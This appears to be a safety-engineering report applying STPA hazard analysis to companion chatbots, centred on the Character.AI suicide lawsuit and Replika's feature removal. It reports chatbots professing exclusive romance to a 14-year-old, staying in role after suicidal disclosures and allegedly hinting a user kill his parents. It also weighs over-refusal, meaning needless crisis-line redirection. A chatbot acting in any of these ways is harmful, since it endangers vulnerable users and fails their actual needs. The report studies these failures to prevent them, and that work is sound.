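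It is also uncertain whether voice makes dependence worse, because the ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI found slight evidence that it reduced dependence among people who chatted for equally long. A character that professes love for the user might have a different effect from a general-purpose assistant, but nobody has shown this. C4 belongs on an analyst's list, but it explains less about this case than C1 to C3.

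### What the parents could know

C5 is unsafe because of something the parents could not see. They had delayed letting their son use the internet and had warned him about predators and bullying. When he changed, they found him a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, talked to them about social media addiction and advised him to cut down. When he got into trouble at school in February 2024, taking his phone fitted that advice. As far as they understood AI products, they thought they were a creative game for children.

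The feedback the parents got afterwards was reassuring. He watched television and seemed to his mother to be coping without his phone. She learned only after his death that he had tried to reach Character.AI on her Kindle and her work computer. On earlier occasions he had sneaked his phone back or found an old device, but many teenagers would do the same to reach their friends. The parents and the therapist each had a wrong process model because nobody had given them the information that would have corrected it.

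A parent who had known about the character might have sat with him, told the therapist or reduced his access in stages, though these steps may not have saved him. The complaint says that he took his life when he lost access to the app, but he died moments after regaining it. He had suddenly lost access for five days (H-3) and then had a conversation that did not lead him to help (H-2). The timing can't show how much either contributed, or whether something else mattered more.

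### Other families and the states

Garcia's was the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by her lawyers. Many others followed. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) describes multiple lawsuits from families who claimed their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. A CNN report, republished by Egypt Independent as *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), also covers claims about teenagers' mental health more generally.

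The states' complaints are broader, and Kentucky has filed one of its own. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) summarises a notice that a coalition of attorneys general from states including Kentucky, California and New York sent to the bankruptcy court in October 2026. The states say the company marketed its app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". They want any sale to address child safety, age checks and privacy. The notice is not a lawsuit, but it reserves the states' right to object.

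C2 and C3 recur most clearly. The families' claims concern young people who came to harm while using the service, and the states are asking for the age checks whose absence is C3. C1 probably recurs too, since Harrison Dupré reports that characters acted as romantic partners to many young users. In the suit that Knox and colleagues mention, a companion allegedly hinted that a user should kill his parents, and so worked against the adults who might have limited its use. C4 doesn't appear in these accounts of the other cases.

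The states also raise the problem of chatbots that pose as doctors, which C1 to C5 leave out. Setzer talked to a character that called itself a licensed therapist, and according to the complaint, the characters featured most often included supposed mental health professionals. A user who believes he is already talking to a therapist has less reason to look for a real one, so the impersonation leads to H-2 even if the character is kind and sensible. An analyst working for the states would probably add it as a sixth unsafe control action.

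### The defence

Character.AI's lawyers focused on legal arguments because a motion to dismiss is not meant for disputing facts. They argued first that the First Amendment bars all of Garcia's claims, since users have a right to receive the characters' messages. They compared the characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, both of which American courts have protected.

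Second, the defendants argued that Character.AI is a service, so strict product liability does not apply to it. That rule covers only products, and it can make a manufacturer owe damages for a defective one even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. Third, they said the company had no special relationship with Setzer and so no duty to prevent his suicide. They also objected to the claim that the company should have warned parents, because Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's devices, used parental controls or read the warnings that come with software.

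Two other defences would have mattered more at a trial. The first was that something other than the app caused the death. A jury would have heard about the diagnosis, the trouble at school, the lost sleep and the therapist's belief that social media was to blame. Garcia's lawyers would have answered that the app caused most of these.

The other was that the company already moderated its service. The complaint alleges that Character.AI was not enforcing its guidelines and asks for more prominent disclaimers, so the company evidently had some of each. A company can fairly point out that no filter catches everything. That might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, but an analyst would still list C1 and C2.

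### What the court decided and left open

| Question | Ruling in May 2025 | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Are the characters' replies protected speech? | The company may assert its users' rights, but the court was "not prepared" to call the replies speech at that stage | Whether they are speech |
| Is the app a product? | Yes, where a claim concerns the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it | Whether the design was defective |
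| Did the company owe a duty of care? | Garcia's allegations were enough, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control | Whether it broke that duty, and whether this caused the death |
| Can Google be liable? | The claims that it supplied a component and aided the company could proceed | What Google supplied and knew |
| Can a Florida court try the founders? | They could challenge this again after 90 days | The answer |
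| Did the defendants intentionally inflict emotional distress on Garcia? | No, because they directed nothing at her and she was not present | Nothing |

The court's reasoning on duty is similar to STPA. A duty to prevent suicide usually depends on custody, and Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of her son. The court relied instead on a Florida rule that imposes a duty on anyone who creates a general, foreseeable risk and can control it. A hazard analyst also starts with the controllers who could have changed the outcome, but doesn't assign liability.

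The ruling on products divides the unsafe control actions less neatly. The court listed the design choices that Garcia complained of, including the lack of age checks, the absence of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms. C3 and C4 are plainly design choices too. In C1, the request for fidelity is expression, but making that request to a user who has given his age as 14 also reflects the system's design. The court said that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which lets the claims go ahead without settling how a jury should separate expression from design.

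Eric Goldman, a law professor, calls this division nonsensical. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app says and does, and that design choices are part of the developer's expression. He has a good point about C1, but the argument is less convincing for C3, because an age check works the same way whatever the characters say.

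The court wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech. It drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to AI. Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is who the speaker is. He expected the defendants to argue the point again once both sides had gathered evidence, and he thought several other rulings could also change then. The judge left open whether chatbot output lacks the human intent needed for speech, although Tech Justice Law says the judge concluded that it does.

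### Settlement, bankruptcy and sale

No court will now answer these questions in Garcia's case. Harrison Dupré reports that Character.AI settled several of the lawsuits early in 2026, linking to CNN coverage from 7 January, but gives no terms. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) puts Garcia's settlement in 2025, so the exact date is unclear. Either way, the case ended before 4 May 2026, the deadline for both sides to finish gathering evidence. A settlement is not an admission. Companies settle strong cases as well as weak ones to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, and a bereaved family has its own reasons not to want one.

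When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, "coupled with" possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed development costs. It would be an exaggeration to say the lawsuits brought the company down. If the complaint's estimates are even roughly right, in 2024, before Garcia sued, the company was already spending about twenty times its subscription revenue.

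The company has chosen two buyers. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new entity backed by the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, would get the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to use some of the company's intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*.

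The sale will change who controls the service. Harrison Dupré reports that Disney plans to hire most of the company's staff, which would separate the app from many of the people who know how its safeguards work and why. The company says that the app's buyer, Smirks and Pangs, is committed to maintaining its safety standards, but that commitment would be hard to keep if the engineers who built the safeguards have left.

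The company also says that no accounts of users under 18 will transfer. It had already barred these users from open-ended chat in late 2025, so most of their loss has probably already happened. The company can keep this promise only if it knows which users are under 18. If a 15-year-old signed up with a false date of birth and the company never noticed, the buyer will receive her account, characters and chats, with her still listed as an adult.

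### What an untried record can show

The public record is better evidence of what the characters wrote than of how their messages affected users. Garcia's lawyers picked the exchanges from ten months of chats, so the exchanges may not be typical, but even a few show that C1 and C2 could happen. Setzer's journal is good evidence of dependence. He wrote that he could not go a single day without the character, and that when they were apart both of them would "get really depressed and go crazy". He also listed not being lonely among the things he was grateful for, so the companion was giving him something he valued.

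The case that the app caused his decline rests mainly on timing. He began using it in April 2023 and had become withdrawn by May or June. But depression often begins in the early teens, and a boy becoming depressed for other reasons might also start spending his evenings with a chatbot. His withdrawal and his use of the app could then have made each other worse. The record doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

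Garcia's lawyers argued in September 2025 that causation was a matter for a jury. They said their most significant evidence was a message Setzer sent to the character minutes before he died. The public copy of their brief redacts it. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read it herself because the company claimed it was a trade secret. The message might show what he was thinking about, but it would be much weaker evidence of whether he would have lived if he had never downloaded the app.

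Some people see the blame placed on chatbots as a moral panic, in which adults hold the newest medium responsible for distress that has older causes. The order cites cases in which American courts refused to hold the makers of Dungeons & Dragons and violent video games liable for deaths. Goldman places Garcia's suit among a growing number of online addiction cases and quotes a ruling about Roblox, a gaming platform, in which the judge thought "addictive" was just another way of saying engaging. According to the complaint, a therapist who met Setzer five times mistakenly blamed social media, which suggests that lawyers who never met him could also be wrong about the cause.

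Base rates are another reason for caution in blaming a chatbot for a death. Suppose, using round figures for illustration, that a service has two million teenage users and that five in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 100 of its users would die by suicide each year even if the service had no effect, and some of them would leave upsetting chats behind. If the service raised the risk by a tenth, there would be 110 deaths, and nobody could tell from the transcripts which ten would not otherwise have happened. If it also prevented ten deaths, as some of Replika's users suggest a companion can, the total would stay at 100.

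Character.AI differs from the publishers blamed in older panics because its model replied to a user who wrote that he wanted to die, and its servers kept the messages. A rule book can't reply to a note in its margin, and its publisher never sees the note. This difference doesn't prove that the replies caused harm, but the company could have changed what happened next in a way that a publisher could not. The moral panic argument is a good reason to doubt that chatbots explain teenage suicide in general, but it gives little reason to leave C2 in a product, because the case for fixing C2 doesn't depend on proving that it caused this death.

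Finding out whether such replies raise the risk of suicide would take data on many users. A researcher could compare what happened to teenagers whose characters stayed in role after they sent a suicidal message with what happened to similar teenagers who got a crisis message instead. Character.AI's records of minors' chats would be an obvious place to start. Keeping those records from the buyer protects the privacy of the young people who wrote them, but it may also prevent researchers from using some of the best evidence.

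## What could have been identified before launch

Anyone who has read the Garcia complaint can identify C2, in which the model continues role-play after a user voices suicidal thoughts, but it is harder to say whether anyone could have identified it in 2022. An unsafe control action (UCA) therefore counts as identifiable here only if it follows from the product's design and from knowledge that was public, or that the company held, on a stated date.

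One date won't do for either company, because the products changed and so did the evidence about them.

| Date | What the company did | Evidence that had appeared by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Luka launched Replika | Accounts of how people took to ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s |
| Around the end of 2020 | Luka began charging for romantic features | Three years of forum posts by Replika users |
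| September 2022 | Character.AI opened on the web | Two research papers on how people respond to humanlike text; Google's refusal to release the founders' earlier chatbot, as alleged |
| February 2023 | Luka removed erotic role-play | A published study of dependence on Replika |
| May 2023 | Character.AI launched its mobile app | Replika users' grief; a death in Belgium linked to a chatbot |

### What people knew, and when

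Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He concluded that brief use of a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". So in 2017 Luka could have known that people will confide in a chatbot within minutes. It could not have learned from ELIZA what happens after three years of daily conversation, or when a company takes the chatbot away.

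Two papers from 2021 applied the warning to language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that people read meaning and intention into fluent text even when no person wrote it. That December, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister company, warned in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* that people who see a conversational system as humanlike may rely on it too much or use it unsafely.

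Character.AI's founders may have heard this directly. According to Garcia's allegations, as summarised in an order by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, they asked Google in 2021 to release LaMDA, the chatbot they had built there, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text", a concern the court explained by quoting Bender's paper. The founders left that November to start their own company. In June 2022, three months before Character.AI opened, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tested LaMDA as part of his job, told the Washington Post that he believed it was sentient, which suggested that a lonely teenager might come to believe the same of a chatbot.

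All of this concerned how people perceive chatbots. The evidence about dependence came from Replika's users, who had been describing it on public forums for years. Laestadius and colleagues published a study of those posts in December 2022, too late to inform Character.AI's web launch but about two months before Luka removed erotic role-play.

On 28 March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after about six weeks of conversations, many of them about climate change, with a character named Eliza on the Chai app. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot. Her account did not establish that the chatbot caused his death, but a company about to launch a similar app had good reason to read the report.

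Sewell Setzer's dates don't quite fit the table. According to the court order, he downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023 but the mobile app launched in May, so he may have started on the website. The Belgian report came before both dates, but well after the company opened the website to the public.

### Sorting the eight unsafe control actions

The table sorts the UCAs from the two cases by how much an analyst needed to know to identify them. "Control structure alone" means an analyst could have identified the UCA from the diagram of who controls what and an ordinary list of losses that includes death and lasting psychological harm. C3 has two rows because its two halves fall into different categories.

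| Unsafe control action | Date of test | What an analyst needed |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Luka removes a relationship feature from attached users without notice | February 2023 | Knowledge then available |
| R2: Luka explains and offers support too late | February 2023 | Knowledge then available |
| R3: Luka provides no age check while the app allows sexual role-play | Around the end of 2020 | Control structure alone |
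| C1: The model professes exclusive romantic attachment to a minor | September 2022 | Knowledge then available |
| C2: The model continues role-play after a user voices suicidal thoughts | September 2022 | Control structure alone |
| C3: The company offers the app from age 12 without effective limits on age | May 2023 | Control structure alone |
| C3: The company offers the app without effective limits on use | May 2023 | Knowledge then available |
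| C4: The company promotes immersive features to a user whose use is escalating | November 2023 | Clear only afterwards, if at all |
| C5: Adults cut off a deeply attached user at once | May 2023 | Knowledge then available |

R3 and the age half of C3 would have been the easiest to identify before launch. Luka excluded minors, and Character.AI's app had a minimum age, but neither company had feedback on users' actual ages. An analyst drawing that control loop would see that the feedback arrow was missing. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Garrett Holthaus describes the same thing happening with software. His team drew a control structure with only four boxes and immediately saw that one controller lacked the information it needed to make decisions.

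C2 also depends on the fact that some people who type into a text box open to the public will be suicidal. This could be known without a language model. By 2016, Adam Miner and colleagues had tested how Siri and three other phone assistants responded to statements about suicide, and two of the assistants already referred the user to a helpline.

For C1, the diagram shows that romantic role-play from the model could reach a minor. An analyst could also have foreseen that the character might ask for exclusivity, because the model imitates fiction, where jealous lovers are common, and because of how Replika had been behaving. No analyst would have predicted that a dragon queen character would ask a 14-year-old to stay faithful, but the UCA doesn't depend on that detail.

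R1 depends on users being "attached". In 2017 an analyst could only have guessed that users would mourn a lost feature. By February 2023 Luka had been selling romantic partner status for about two years, and distraught users had already written that they needed their companions when the company put erotic messages behind a paywall. An analyst who had identified R1 could then have identified R2 by asking whether Luka might announce the change too late. The part of C3 about use rests on the same evidence of dependence, which by May 2023 included a published study.

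The company could have identified C5, but the parents who took the action could not. By May 2023 newspapers had reported the grief of Replika's users, and anyone who included parents in the diagram would have seen that their strongest control action was to take the phone away. According to the complaint, Setzer's parents thought the app was a creative game. Only the company could have warned parents that a sudden cut-off might be dangerous for a child attached to a character.

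An analyst could have written the sentence for C4 in November 2023, when Character.AI gave subscribers its voice feature. But there is still no good evidence that voice deepens dependence, so C4 remains a suspicion.

### Working C2 before the launch

Suppose an analyst at Character.AI examines the system in August 2022, a month before the website opens. The loss is death by self-harm (L-1), and the hazard is a user in suicidal crisis who stays in a conversation that doesn't connect them to help (H-2). The controller is the model, its feedback is the user's messages, and its control action is to continue the role-play. Nobody at the company reads the conversation as it happens.

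Thomas's *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* describes a method in which analysts list the situations a controller might face and mark the ones in which each action is hazardous. In his example, opening a train door is hazardous while the train is moving, and keeping it shut is hazardous if the train has stopped and there is a fire. The table below applies this method to the chatbot and shows whether each action could leave a person in crisis without help.

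| What the user has written | Continue the role-play | End the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about suicide | No | No |
| A character in the story wants to die, and the user is plainly writing fiction | No | No, though it spoils the story |
| Somebody wants to die, and it is unclear whether it is the character or the user | Yes | Yes |
| The user wants to die | Yes | Yes |

In the last two rows, both actions are hazardous. Thomas found the same conflict with a steam valve in a nuclear plant. If a pipe has burst and the backup cooling is inadequate, closing the valve cuts off the only cooling that works, while leaving it open may spread contamination. A table like this helps engineers find such conflicts while they can still add another option. The option missing from the chatbot is to step out of the story and keep talking while connecting the user to a person.

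The table also shows that H-2 is worded too narrowly, because someone whose chat has just ended is no longer "in a conversation". An analyst would probably widen the hazard to cover this case. STPA allows such changes, and teams often revise a hazard after seeing what it leaves out.

The analyst now writes the unsafe control action (UCA) in full: the model continues role-play too long after a user writes that they want to die. The analyst then looks for causes, which *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) divides into four groups according to where the control loop goes wrong.

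| Where the loop goes wrong | Scenario for C2 |
|---|---|
| The controller | The message is plain, but the model continues the story because its training and the character's description both favour staying in role |
| The feedback | The user speaks through an invented persona, or disclosed the danger so long ago that the model no longer has the message |
| The path from controller to process | The model steps out of role, but the user edits that reply or asks for another one, and the story resumes |
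| The controlled process | The model steps out of role and gives a helpline number, but the user ignores it and is still alone |

The analyst has to consider causes that involve a failure, such as a crashed filter, as well as causes in which everything works. All four scenarios in the table could happen without any failure. For the first scenario, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) suggests also asking what the controller assumes before any feedback arrives. On a role-play service, the model by default treats everything as fiction. The analyst would then ask which message should change that default, and for how long. If the change lasts for only one reply, the character will soon be back in the story.

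None of this required a psychologist or any research on companions. It might have taken an afternoon, since Thomas reports that specialists on a real project supplied the causes for one class of scenario in under fifteen minutes. The top two scenarios in the table also resemble the events Garcia alleges, in which her son's earlier messages were explicit and his last ones were ambiguous.

The analysis would not have predicted his death or any other. In *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation*, Leveson describes the goal as designing a safe system, not predicting the likelihood of a loss. An executive in August 2022 could not have used STPA to estimate how many users would be harmed, and might have found it less persuasive for that reason.

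### Has STPA found real accidents in advance?

The best way to test a hazard analysis method is to give analysts the design of a system that has had an accident, without telling them about the accident, and see who finds the cause. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, sponsored a test of this kind. Thomas describes it as a blind study of several methods, applied to a system that injects coolant at high pressure into a nuclear reactor. According to the *STPA Handbook*, only STPA found the cause in some comparisons where analysts had not been told about an accident. The handbook also says that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and others.

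That is impressive, but the people who developed the method also wrote the handbook, and "some" comparisons may mean very few. Thomas was also close to the EPRI work. The transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013) lists him in EPRI's delegation at a meeting where it presented its comparison to the US nuclear regulator's advisers. A method may do unusually well when someone who helped to invent it applies it.

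An example from the same meeting shows how hard it is to separate a method from its user. EPRI described a cooling-water system with a main controller and a standby. The failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) concluded that the standby would take over if the main controller failed. John Stetkar, a committee member, pointed out that nobody had asked what would happen if the standby had failed too. He thought the fault might lie with the person doing the FMEA and not with FMEA itself. A fault tree, one of the methods that STPA's supporters consider outdated, quickly found the dangerous pairs of failures. EPRI's research later concluded that no single method was enough for digital systems.

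The main evidence from software is a Google pilot cited in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. Two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Doing the analysis up front "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made after the incidents had happened, and Thomas co-wrote the account.

A USENIX article by Google engineers analyses one such incident. A program at Google reduced the computing quota of any service that seemed to be using less than its share. In 2021 it received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service and scheduled a cut. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that people could object, but warned no one, and the cut caused a large outage. The engineers say that a scenario with a wrong usage figure "quickly jumped out" when they applied STPA. This is unsurprising, because they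 already knew about the outage.

The article also makes a claim more relevant to prediction, that Google's teams have since found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems and fixed problems before they caused an outage. Each analysis took weeks of engineers' time. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, likewise says that using the method during design has prevented major incidents. These claims are plausible but hard to check, because nobody can know whether the outages and incidents would have happened without the analysis.

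Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, reports on seminars and workshops that about 60 of the nuclear regulator's staff attended. Participants used STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. They also worried that the results depend on the analyst's competence, and said that the agency had no criteria for judging it.

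This is fair evidence that STPA finds design flaws that other methods miss, and weaker evidence that it finds the accidents that will happen. All of it comes from reactors and software, where engineers can trace the technical mechanism of an accident. C2 and R3 are similar because each is a missing requirement in a design. R1 is less like anything researchers have tested the method on, because the harm lies in how people feel about what they have lost.

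### Hindsight and the list of losses

People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a passage about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who were also told how it had supposedly ended judged that ending more likely than those who weren't. Asking them to answer as if they didn't know the ending made little difference.

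The sorting above has the same problem. Its dates keep later facts out of the analysis, but the analyst still knows where to look. The table marks C4 alone as clear only in hindsight, which is suspicious because all eight UCAs come from incidents whose outcomes were known. An analyst who starts with a death and works backwards will naturally choose the actions that seem to lead to it, then find grounds for each.

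That a problem is easy to explain is therefore poor evidence that a team would have found it. The blog Entropic Thoughts argues that anyone would understand almost any reliability problem if told about it, and that the difficulty is directing attention to it beforehand. Thomas makes a similar point about the Mars Polar Lander, whose missing software requirement is obvious once the scenario is written down. The lander's engineers missed it among a mass of design documents and safety assessments.

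A real team would also have had to consider many more UCAs than these eight. Ali Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with 20 control actions can produce 80 UCAs and 320 loss scenarios, because each control action can be unsafe in four ways and each of those can have four kinds of cause. The companion service control structure set out earlier has more than 30 control actions, from a regulator's fines to a user's decision to leave. At the same rate, it would produce at least 120 UCAs and 480 scenarios. The eight UCAs from the two cases would be about one in fifteen of the total, and nothing would mark them as the ones that would matter.

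A team could begin with the worst loss, death, and with the controller closest to it, the model. The model has four control actions in that structure (replying, playing roles, recalling past details and offering crisis information), which gives 16 UCAs and 64 scenarios. C2 would be among them, and the team could discuss the 16 UCAs in a morning. R1 and C5 would come much later, if the team got that far.

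STPA searches only for causes of the losses that somebody names in the first step, and a company might not have named psychological harm or lost companionship. A company that listed death, offensive content, data breaches and damage to its reputation would still have found C2, because C2 leads to death, and would probably have found R3. It would have had little reason to write R1, R2 or C5. Statistical evidence that abrupt withdrawal is followed by more suicidal language appeared only in 2026, so in February 2023 the case for treating the removal as dangerous rested mostly on psychological harm and lost companionship. Weidinger's paper shows that researchers could name overreliance as a risk in 2021. It is much less certain that a product team would have counted it as a loss.

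A prospective trial would do more to settle what analysts can identify before launch than further argument about Replika and Character.AI. Several teams could each analyse a companion service before it launches and deposit a list of predicted problems with a third party. Two years later, researchers could compare the lists with what had gone wrong, counting both correct and incorrect predictions.

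### Would HAZOP or an expert have done as well?

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1960s, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late" and "other than" to each part of a design. For a pipe, "more flow" might lead the team to ask about a burst tank. For a companion chatbot, applying "late" to the end of role-play leads almost immediately to C2, and applying "more" to hours of use raises the question of dependence.

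HAZOP is weaker where the design has nothing to apply a guide word to. Replika had no age check, so the drawing might not have shown one for the team to test with "no", though a good chair would probably have asked about it. R1 and C5 are a bigger problem for HAZOP because they begin with executives and parents, who don't usually appear on a drawing of the software. An STPA diagram includes them from the start.

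Leveson says that STPA finds more causes than HAZOP and other traditional methods, at a cost "orders of magnitude less", but her slides give no figures for the comparison. In a 2014 review of HAZOP, STPA and two other methods for VTT, a Finnish research centre, Ossi Teikari reports that STPA has found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed. This supports Leveson's claim that STPA finds more, but it does not show that HAZOP would have missed anything in a chatbot.

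An ordinary expert review might have been the quickest way to find C2. A suicide prevention clinician given an hour with an early version of Character.AI would very likely have typed in a suicidal message to see what happened. A child psychiatrist would have asked about age and romance, which covers R3, C1 and half of C3. A psychotherapist might even have raised R1, because therapists plan carefully for the end of treatment.

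Experts tend to find what their training has taught them to look for, and each of them would have seen part of the system. STPA adds a routine for going through everyone's actions, including those that look harmless. For example, analysts have to write down when it would be unsafe for leadership to remove a feature. They also assign each problem to a controller and consider what that controller can know. This routine makes the most difference for R1, R2 and C5. For C2, a clinician could have done about as well in an afternoon, and a team using STPA would want a clinician anyway.

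### From knowing to acting

Cost doesn't explain why a company with investors would skip all of these methods. Assuming the two engineers in Google's pilot worked half-time and each cost $300,000 a year, the pilot cost about $125,000. Character.AI raised $193 million around the time it launched its mobile app, so a similar analysis would have cost less than a thousandth of that. Repeating the work after each major update would cost more, and Luka had far less to spend in 2017.

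Time and habit may be bigger obstacles. Holthaus reports that only about half of those who registered for Google's first three-day STPA workshop turned up. People who attended workshops enjoyed them, but most didn't go on to try the method on their own systems, even though Google was paying for the training and publicly promoting the method. A start-up racing to release a chatbot would have had even less patience for it.

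Some organisations do act on what they find. In slides on using STPA in subsea engineering, HyungJun Kim describes an analysis of the US missile defence system, which had already been through the standard hazard analyses. Two people spent three months on STPA and found so many flaws that deployment was delayed six months while engineers fixed them. But the customer was a government that badly needed the system to work, and no competitor was about to deploy one first.

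If Garcia's allegations are right, Google and Character.AI's founders had much the same warning in 2021, and Google responded by keeping LaMDA from the public, while the founders left and launched a similar product. The warning was a general one about users reading too much into text, and nobody is alleged to have shown them C2. C2's specific description of a suicidal user and a character that stays in role would have been harder to dismiss. It might also have worried the company's lawyers, because a dated list of unsafe control actions that nobody had fixed would help a plaintiff show that the company knowingly disregarded a risk.

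## From unsafe control actions to safety requirements and tests

Engineers can use a list of unsafe control actions (UCAs) once each entry has a requirement that a product either passes or fails. "The chatbot should support users' wellbeing" is too vague, because two testers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether the chatbot complied. Each requirement also needs a test before release and a signal to monitor afterwards, in case the test missed something.

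### Five requirements a developer could check

Safety engineers record these links in a traceability table, so anyone who wants to drop a requirement can see which hazard would return. This report's table covers five UCAs from the two cases. Its requirements and numbers are proposals, not the terms of any law or company policy.

| UCA and hazard | Requirement | Test before release | Signal after release |
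|---|---|---|---|
| R1: The company removes a relationship feature from attached users without notice (H-3, abrupt loss of the companion) | Adults get 30 days' notice, an end date, a copy of their conversations and a farewell session | Long-term users try the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and say whether the companion is still the same | Loneliness and distress scores for three months, compared with users who kept the feature |
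| R3: The company provides no age check while the app allows sexual role-play (H-4, a minor in such role-play) | Sexual role-play stays off until the user has shown they are an adult | Testers pose as minors, state their age in chat and try to start a sexual scene | Share of unlocked accounts whose users later mention being under 18 |
| C1: The model professes exclusive romantic attachment to a minor (H-1, growing reliance and shrinking support; H-4) | The model never expresses romantic interest in a minor or discourages other relationships, whatever the character's description says | Simulated teenagers chat with possessive characters for 400 messages | Rate of such replies in a random sample of minors' chats |
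| C2: The model continues role-play after a user voices suicidal thoughts (H-2, a crisis conversation that leads to no help) | The next reply leaves the story, asks about safety and offers a connection to a person | Simulated users disclose suicidal thoughts at different points in long chats | Share of real disclosures after which the story continued |
| C4: The company promotes immersive features to a user whose use is escalating (H-1) | Promotions skip anyone whose weekly hours have risen by half in a month | Engineers run the targeting rule on past accounts and count the escalating users it selects | Dependence scores of users who got the feature early, compared with those who got it late |

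The R1 test could have shown Luka that it was changing more than explicit scenes. The thirty-day notice period is a guess, since the evidence supports practical help better than any particular length of notice. The notice doesn't apply to sexual role-play with minors, which has to stop at once.

Features such as voice are only suspected of deepening dependence, so C4 sets a mild requirement and its monitoring also serves as an experiment. A company could test the suspicion by giving voice to a random half of its subscribers three months before the rest.

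### Setting a threshold for C2

To make the C2 requirement checkable, a developer has to decide what counts as a disclosure, how fast the model must react, what it must do and how often it may fail. For example, the rule might say that when any user plainly writes that they want to die, the model must leave the story in its next reply and not resume it in that session. If it is unclear whether the user or a character wants to die, the model would have to ask.

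A reasonable first threshold is a failure rate below 1%, which the company must show with 95% confidence when tested after 1, 10, 50, 200 and 400 messages. The later tests matter because safeguards can weaken in long conversations, as OpenAI has admitted about its own.

If the true failure rate is f, the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The company needs to run enough tests to bring that chance below 5% for any f above its limit. The table applies this to a service with a million weekly users, assuming that 0.15% of them write something explicit about suicide, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT.

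| Replies that comply | People failed each week | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75 | 59 |
| 99% | 15 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1.5 | 2,995 |

At 99%, the five points require 1,495 test conversations. A clinician who spent three minutes reviewing the end of each would finish in about 75 hours, which even a small company can afford. At 99.9%, it would take about 750 hours. Fifteen people a week is still too many, so 99% makes sense only as a launch condition that the company tightens once it has an automated judge that agrees with its clinicians. The arithmetic also assumes that the conversations differ from one another, so running one script 299 times would prove very little.

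If the only threshold were for missed disclosures, a chatbot could pass by showing everybody a helpline number. Critics say the law is already pushing companies that way. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* argues that companies will push the 988 crisis line at any hint of distress, which can make people who came looking for something else feel ashamed or frustrated. Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT's teen version provide some support for this.

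C2 therefore needs a second limit, on unnecessary interruptions. If the model may interrupt up to 5% of plainly fictional conversations about death, a novelist who writes a scene about death every night could be interrupted about once every three weeks. The 5% limit is a judgement about how much annoyance is tolerable, and a company could defend a different figure.

The model must also keep replying when a user is in crisis. One California bill, according to a State Assembly analysis, would block all further replies after a credible expression of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed it. The review might bring help, but the chatbot would not answer anything the person wrote in the meantime.

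A model can also keep replying but do less to encourage the person to talk. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 therapists and trainees play five fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each message revealed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The therapists rated 829 replies on five points, including whether the model named the risk, showed concern and invited the person to go on talking. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite further conversation, which goes against clinical practice. Judd and colleagues note that asking people about suicide in clinical settings does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

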